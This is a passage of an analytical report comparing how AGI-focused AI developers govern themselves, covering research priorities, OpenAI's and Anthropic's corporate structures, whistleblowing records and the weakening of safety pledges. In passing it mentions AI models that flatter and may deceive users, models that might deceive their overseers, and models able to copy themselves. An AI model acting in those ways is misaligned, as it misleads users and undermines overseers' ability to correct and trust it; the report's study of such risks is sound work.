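Selling to consumers seems to explain many of these incidents better than aiming for AGI does. Meta's chatbots had drawn complaints about minors before the company adopted superintelligence as a goal, and a company that sells only to businesses would have few lonely teenagers among its users, whatever its view of AGI. But a company that needs revenue from a mass audience to fund AGI development may take on these risks because of its goal, and the incident records aren't enough to rule that out.

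### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only companies graded above an F for existential safety, also have the three best grades for current harms. xAI and Mistral failed both. If a focus on AGI redirected safety work, the companies best prepared for catastrophe should do worse on everyday harms, so these grades are good evidence against a strong trade-off across companies. A trade-off could still exist inside each company, because rich companies can afford more of both kinds of work. OpenAI, for example, might have done more about self-harm if it had worried less about bioweapons.

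The White House scores are consistent with a milder form of redirection. The AGI-focused developers lead the other 13 companies by 66 percentage points on red-teaming, which covers bias as well as weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They lead by only 25 points on research into risks to society, which includes privacy and the protection of children. Anthropic fits the pattern best. It earned every point for red-teaming but none for advancing privacy, and its score for research on risks to society was no higher than IBM's.

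Published research shows more directly what companies pay attention to. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

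Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. But companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and their attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise once people use a model, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table gives the number of papers on each problem, adjusted for shared authorship.

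| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 24 | 28 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |
| **All papers on generative AI** | **1,527** | **3,578** |

Companies neglect research on misinformation and medicine most. They published less than half as many papers as the universities overall, but nearly as many on accuracy. They have a commercial reason to work on accuracy, because made-up answers annoy paying customers, and a reason to avoid studying addiction, because a paper showing that a chatbot is addictive could be used as evidence in court. This pattern fits commercial incentives at least as well as it fits a preoccupation with AGI.

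Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about existential risk led companies to look for danger inside the model and overlook how people use it, and that OpenAI moved away from its early work on deployed systems. They don't test either explanation. Their totals can't show whether a focus on AGI is responsible, because they combine AGI-focused developers with Microsoft and Meta and include no company like IBM. Google DeepMind alone accounts for 63% of the company papers. Universities, which have no AGI product to build, gave deployed systems only slightly more attention than companies did. Counting papers also leaves out unpublished work, such as the filters that product teams build to block harmful requests.

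Some research serves both AGI safety and the protection of current users. Alignment researchers study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a model that flatters people may also deceive them. The same tendency can make a chatbot agree with someone who is suicidal. Strauss and colleagues list Anthropic's work on sycophancy among the exceptions to the neglect of deployed systems. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering, and since GPT-5.3 it has tested new models for effects on mental health.

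The overlap has limits. None of the company or university papers on behaviour that Strauss and colleagues found dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with chatbots, the subject of several of the lawsuits. A count of papers also can't show whether a company moved researchers away from everyday harms when it adopted the AGI goal, because the company could keep publishing their earlier work for a year or more.

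## Checking whether company structures built around AGI hold

A company's managers can usually abandon a safety policy when it becomes inconvenient, unless somebody else has the power to stop them. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all worried about leaving AGI to an ordinary company that answers to its shareholders, and each group tried to place its company under some other authority. Some of these arrangements protect managers from investors who want faster profits, while others let somebody overrule the managers. If a company has only the first kind, its safety depends on its managers' judgement.

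### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and to help it instead, would be hard to enforce. The promise, which the Future of Life Institute calls the "assist clause", applies only to a project that is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the charter names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies. The charter is also a statement of principles, not a contract, so a rival probably couldn't sue OpenAI for failing to help.

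OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the promise. It may never have seen a reason to, because the leading American developers are so close together that each can expect to reach AGI first. Altman has written that OpenAI knows how to build AGI (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). If he believes this, he is unlikely to conclude that a rival is ahead.

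### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders thought this would let them pursue AGI "unencumbered by profit incentives". When it needed more money, it added a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and employees could earn from it, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. If AGI turned out to be worth trillions, the cap would keep most of that money out of private hands and give investors less reason to hurry. But OpenAI never made the size of the cap clear, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it would restrain investors and employees.

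OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

An independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not over safety concerns, although people often describe the episode as a safety-focused board losing to financial interests. The episode therefore can't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, since employees might be more sympathetic in that case. It does show that the legal right to remove a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff and investors want him back, because a board can't run a laboratory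 without researchers or money.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of its business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charity. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise more money. Critics wrote an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025, the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

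OpenAI completed a revised plan that October. The business did become a public benefit corporation, and ordinary shares replaced the capped ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company. Microsoft holds 27%, and other investors and employees hold the remaining 47%, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

OpenAI's foundation is a minority shareholder in the business, which would normally give it little control. But a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. These powers would be harder for OpenAI to drop than a promise in its charter, because the attorney general can hold the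 company to a signed agreement.

The committee still has to decide to intervene. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the company's leaders can override its internal safety advisers. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", although she thinks the settlement protects the public better than the earlier proposals did. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Aprill also points out that companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves,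 so the committee could stop a release, or fail to stop one, without the public finding out.

### What *Musk v. OpenAI* settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman and the company for turning a charity into a business. He alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

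The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether the restructuring was faithful to OpenAI's founding purpose. The jurors also didn't decide whether Microsoft had assisted in any breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The case did show that a donor who thinks a charity has strayed from its purpose can lose the chance to object by waiting more than three years, which is a short time in which to notice a gradual change. The attorneys general, by contrast, got concessions from OpenAI before it restructured.

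A developer can easily drop a company structure that no official oversees, as Musk's own AI company did. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to the Future of Life Institute, and kept calling itself a benefit corporation in its court case against OpenAI for another year.

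### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI also wrote AGI into its main commercial contract. In 2019 it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, which would stay with the nonprofit. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the companies needed some way to know when AGI had arrived. The charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. In 2023 the companies reportedly adopted a test based on how much profit a system could make, which was easier to measure but didn't show how dangerous the system was.

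In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud service would no longer be the only one to offer direct access to OpenAI's models for software developers.
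- Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030.

But the same agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. The clause no longer served its original purpose, because a declaration of AGI would have changed how the two companies divided the money but not ended Microsoft's access to the technology.

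Even that seems to have lasted only six months. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's published summary doesn't mention AGI, and both Willison and The Verge concluded that the clause no longer applied. They are very probably right, although the contract isn't public.

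Another of the contract's AGI terms had a clearer effect. Goldman and Kahn report that, until October 2025, it barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train. Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days after OpenAI published the new terms. The old restriction held Microsoft back, but it mainly protected OpenAI from a competitor. It also complicates any comparison that treats Microsoft before late 2025 as uninterested in AGI, since the contract gave the company little choice.

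### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for as long as its trust has existed. Its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty protects directors if investors sue over an expensive decision to put safety ahead of profit, but it does less to force them to make such a decision. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and directors have wide discretion over how to strike it.

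The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply the missing pressure. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who choose their own successors and hold a special share that lets them elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the original design would have them choose one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually three, a majority. By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four.

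The trustees don't decide which models to release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. They can advise the company, which must warn them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they object, they have to act through the directors they chose. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic to refer a decision about a dangerous model to the board.

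No public dispute has tested the trust, but a vacancy showed how it could lose its influence. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four board seats, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its papers in late October. That left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive, Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so for about five months he and the two directors the trust hadn't chosen could have outvoted the trust's three. The trustees were partly responsible for this weakness, because they could have filled the seat at any time. Anthropic still hadn't published the trust agreement in early October, so outsiders couldn't check what else might limit the trustees.

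### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A listing normally exposes managers to investors who can vote them out, and Anthropic arranged its shares to prevent this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders keep that majority however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's leaders previously had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

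The listing also limits the trust's control of the other four seats, because one of its four directors has "designated" status. If the trust nominates somebody to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. So the trust controls three seats outright, the founders control another three, and the employees may decide who fills the seventh in a dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

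Listed companies usually need an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders, on that committee. The trust's control over the board has therefore allowed a founder to help decide whether to challenge the trust.

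Giving employees a vote could protect safety, since many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision in 2023, and at a listed company, employees who own shares can see each day what a dispute is costing them. We can only guess which consideration would matter more until a vote is held.

Some of the changes favour the public. A shareholder suing a public benefit corporation for ignoring its purpose needs 2% of the company if it is private, but only $2 million in shares if it is listed. Anthropic has also had to describe its structure in a legal document, and its board has a safety and risk committee. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the trust will have much more influence. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

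The trustees' backgrounds may matter more by then. Anthropic says the trust should include expertise in AI safety. The trust's four members in October 2026 were a global health specialist, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be able to spot a reckless chief executive, but would need advice to judge whether a technical argument for releasing a model was sound.

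### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google agreed but never publicly named the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. One of their ideas was a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

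The founders had little bargaining power after the sale because Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its computing power. No public official had the kind of authority over DeepMind that attorneys general had over a charity like OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute now lists Google DeepMind simply as part of a for-profit company, and its reviewers couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release without Google executives' agreement.

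Meta and Mistral are ordinary for-profit companies, though Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sees the same model in Anthropic's founder share. The structures are similar, but Zuckerberg controls the election of Meta's whole board, while Anthropic's founders control the election of three of seven directors. Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over model releases. Mistral has published neither a safety framework nor an account of who would decide on releases. In practice, DeepMind's position is closer to Meta's than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, even though its founders were thinking about who should control AGI before either of those companies existed.

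### Governance grades and the treatment of dissent

The institute's 2026 index grades each company on governance and accountability using four indicators, only one of which concerns the company's structure. The other three concern whistleblowing, in which staff report wrongdoing or danger. They cover whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To grade the policy's quality, the institute's staff scored 29 features from 0 to 10. The table shows the averages for all features and for those specific to AI, such as protecting somebody who reports a breach of the safety framework.

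| Developer | Governance grade | Whistleblower policy | AI-specific features | Reported treatment of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | 10 | Gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024; no known retaliation since mid-2025 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 6 | Disputes over non-disparagement clauses in 2024; in 2026 fired an executive who had opposed an erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
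| Google DeepMind | C- | 5.6 | 9 | An engineer says Google fired him for protesting against military work; Google denies it |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | 8 | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.5 | 0 | In 2021 fired an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | 0 | Staff leaked details of a project that asked them to record their faces |
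| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | 0 | No reported cases |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | 0 | No reported cases |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | 0 | No reported cases |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead again, but Meta's policy is only slightly worse than theirs, and it protects reports about AI risks better than OpenAI's does. So the AGI-focused leaders have only a small advantage in written policy over another rich American company. California's Senate Bill 53 may explain part of the similarity. It requires large developers, whatever they are trying to build, to give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, and it forbids retaliation. Google's and Meta's scores are also based partly on what they told the institute privately.

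The companies differ more in how they treat critics. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. This was somewhat predictable from the companies' written policies. Meta scored zero on whether its policies state that such agreements can't silence people who report safety problems, while Anthropic and Google each scored 9 and OpenAI 7. But OpenAI and Google had disputes with staff despite their good scores, and the reviewers found that both companies' records fell short of their policies.

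Anthropic has the cleanest record of the large American companies, with two gaps that matter more since its listing. It scored zero for protecting staff who go to the press after other channels fail, and zero for providing a separate way to report senior executives, on which OpenAI and Google both scored 10. No company measures whether its reporting system works or checks for retaliation once an investigation ends, so a lack of reported cases may mean that staff are content or that they are afraid to speak. The reviewers found so little evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral that they disagreed about how to interpret it.

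Anthropic's B grade is based on a structure that has since changed. The company published its plans for the founders' votes after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

### Stronger constraints, or only more elaborate ones

OpenAI's safety committee has a written right to stop a release, and Anthropic's trust can replace directors who ignore a danger. There is no sign of a similar power at Meta or Mistral. To that extent, the expectation of AGI led founders to create constraints that ordinary companies lack. But DeepMind's founders were also worried about AGI and failed to create such constraints, and DeepSeek presents itself as an AGI company but has an ordinary structure.

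Most of the arrangements weakened as the companies needed more money. OpenAI dropped its profit cap and the AGI clause, and Anthropic's founders gained votes just as its trust lost full discretion over one board seat. The main exception is the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which survived because critics could appeal to two attorneys general. Those officials had authority over OpenAI only because its founders, with AGI in mind, had set it up as a charity. The founders' concern about AGI therefore led to a real constraint, but outside officials had to preserve it.

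Anthropic's structure is harder to judge because nobody outside the company has a comparable role. Its founders may use their freedom from investors to be careful, and Amodei's decision to delay training a new model is some evidence that they will. But management made that decision, so it doesn't show whether the trust could stop managers who wanted to continue. The best evidence of a strong constraint would be a case in which the trust, or OpenAI's safety committee, blocked a profitable release against the chief executive's wishes and the decision stood, but neither company has reported one.

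## How safety commitments changed at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their safety commitments since 2023. In practice, such commitments last as long as a company's managers want to keep them. Comparing each company with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing it with IBM or Mistral, because its goal and most of its leaders have stayed the same. But its circumstances changed as AGI came to seem closer, rivals caught up, and revenue grew enormously.

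### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, which it thought might arrive that decade. It also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. Because OpenAI was buying computing power quickly, that amount would become a smaller share of its total, falling to 2% if the total grew tenfold.

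The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with him that the company had more to do. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike was one side of a dispute and soon joined Anthropic, but his complaint is specific, and Fortune's reporting supports it. Among the three companies, this is the clearest case of products and safety research competing for the same chips.

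OpenAI closed a second group, the AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. The team had advised on whether the company and the rest of the world could cope with increasingly powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left so that he could publish more freely, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. In February 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and had made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

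OpenAI still studies alignment after closing a team that worked on it. But a separate team has a leader who can ask for computing power and complain in public if the company refuses. Researchers spread across other groups probably find both harder.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below.

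The second version, in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, but because it must announce any use of the clause, the clause is easier to check than most safety promises.

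A race to AGI would probably also shorten testing, and there is some evidence that it did. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4 two years earlier. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, since automated tests can run overnight but people still need time to look for unexpected dangers.

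### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the firmest commitment of the three companies. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, which covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without help. The policy set measures for each level to prevent theft and misuse.

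Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, if it became able to build them before it could follow the safety procedures for the level they would reach. In a footnote, it said that other companies' catastrophically risky models would not make it acceptable for its own to be risky too. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

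Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI added a similar clause, it added one saying that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to act.

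In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. That May it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the systems that hold its models. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put its level 3 safeguards into use.

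Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes it as the most significant update to the policy so far. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows what happened to the promise to stop.

| Version | Date | When Anthropic would stop |
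|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Will "pause the scaling" or delay release whenever safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Will "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it can't show that it has the required safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | As in 3.0, but "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too |

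An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the two situations in which the company will delay. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead, and it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. In the second, every competitor at the same level can make such an argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither situation covers a careless rival close behind, which is the case in which a race is most dangerous.

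Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic has since revised this definition twice. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, AI that greatly sped up research might not count if other causes slowed progress enough to cancel out the gain. It could still count under another test in the same version if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company concedes that it has found the threshold difficult to define precisely.

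### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the American political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to implement some safeguards for future models on its own. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

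Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

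Some of these reasons were not new. When Anthropic announced the first policy, it warned that the safeguards for level 4 might depend on solving open research problems. Its original answer was to pause. By 2026, Anthropic had changed its view of what a pause would achieve if others kept going. The company expected to face reckless competitors but wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

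Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any laboratory's promises. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a company makes a binding commitment because it expects to want to abandon it later, and a promise it can revise when competition becomes intense offers little protection against competition. In the policy's defence, openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than redefining the safety levels until they are easy to meet, which Anthropic says it decided against.

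### The 2026 training delay

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in an essay that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) records that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

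Endorsements like these had not yet required the companies to give up anything. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each supported an option to slow or pause development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that no company had committed to going first, and that the proposals didn't define what would start or end a pause.

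On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, regardless of what other companies did. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The main aims of the delay were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also held back some model launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

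Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagreed. The group's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait in place as AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same model would gain about two months.

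These estimates cover only how soon dangerous AI arrives. Six more weeks of work on security could still make a theft less likely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay also pointed to another sacrifice in Amodei's essay, moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

The delay is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's argument in February, since Anthropic had neither a long lead nor any assurance that its rivals would wait. It is consistent with the sentence added in April about considering a pause in other situations. But Anthropic chose to pause without having promised to, so nobody outside the company could have held it to the pause or can make it pause again.

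Commercial motives don't explain Anthropic's training delay well, but they may explain its limits. In September, Karpf (2026) complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not enough to postpone the company's stock market listing. The listing went ahead eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, so investors seem not to have minded.

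### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It set critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These are the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model reached the warning threshold for one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the critical level without safeguards.

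The second version, in February 2025, weakened this by making a hold an optional part of the company's response. Google also presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that it might not follow the framework if other developers didn't adopt similar rules. This condition is looser than OpenAI's competitor clause because it applies even if no rival has released anything dangerous, and Google can invoke it without an announcement.

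Over the same period, the framework came to cover more dangers, though Google promised less about stopping if it found one. The 2025 revisions added recommended levels of security against theft and a first plan for models that might deceive the people overseeing them. They also added the risk of harmful manipulation, in which a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, and extended safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally.

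Meta's first framework, in February 2025, committed it to stop developing any model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute counted Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had weakened or voided such pledges, and its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can check the change of wording in the published policies.

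### Closer AGI, closer rivals or more revenue

The table lists the main changes alongside what was happening at each company. The revenue figures are approximate annual rates from company announcements and press reports published within a few months of each change.

| Date and company | Change | Expectations of AGI | Competition | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, OpenAI | Promises 20% of computing power to Superalignment | Superintelligence possible this decade | GPT-4 ahead of every public rival | $1 billion |
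| September 2023, Anthropic | Promises to pause if safety falls behind | Amodei: a model like a well-educated person in two or three years | Behind OpenAI | $0.1 billion |
| May 2024, OpenAI | Ends the Superalignment team | No clear change | Anthropic and Google have roughly caught up with GPT-4 | $3.4 billion |
| October 2024, Anthropic | Adds a competitor clause | Amodei: powerful AI possible by 2026 | Close to OpenAI | Up to $1 billion |
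| February 2025, Google DeepMind | Softens its pause terms | Hassabis: AGI in five to ten years | DeepSeek's R1 appeared two weeks earlier | Not reported separately |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Adds a competitor clause | Altman: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | DeepSeek and Google close | $10 billion |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Makes delays depend on competitors | Amodei: AI may build its successor in one to two years | Ahead in coding, with rivals close | $14 billion |
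| November 2026, Anthropic | Delays training | Amodei: much faster progress since the summer | American rivals a few months apart | Over $65 billion |

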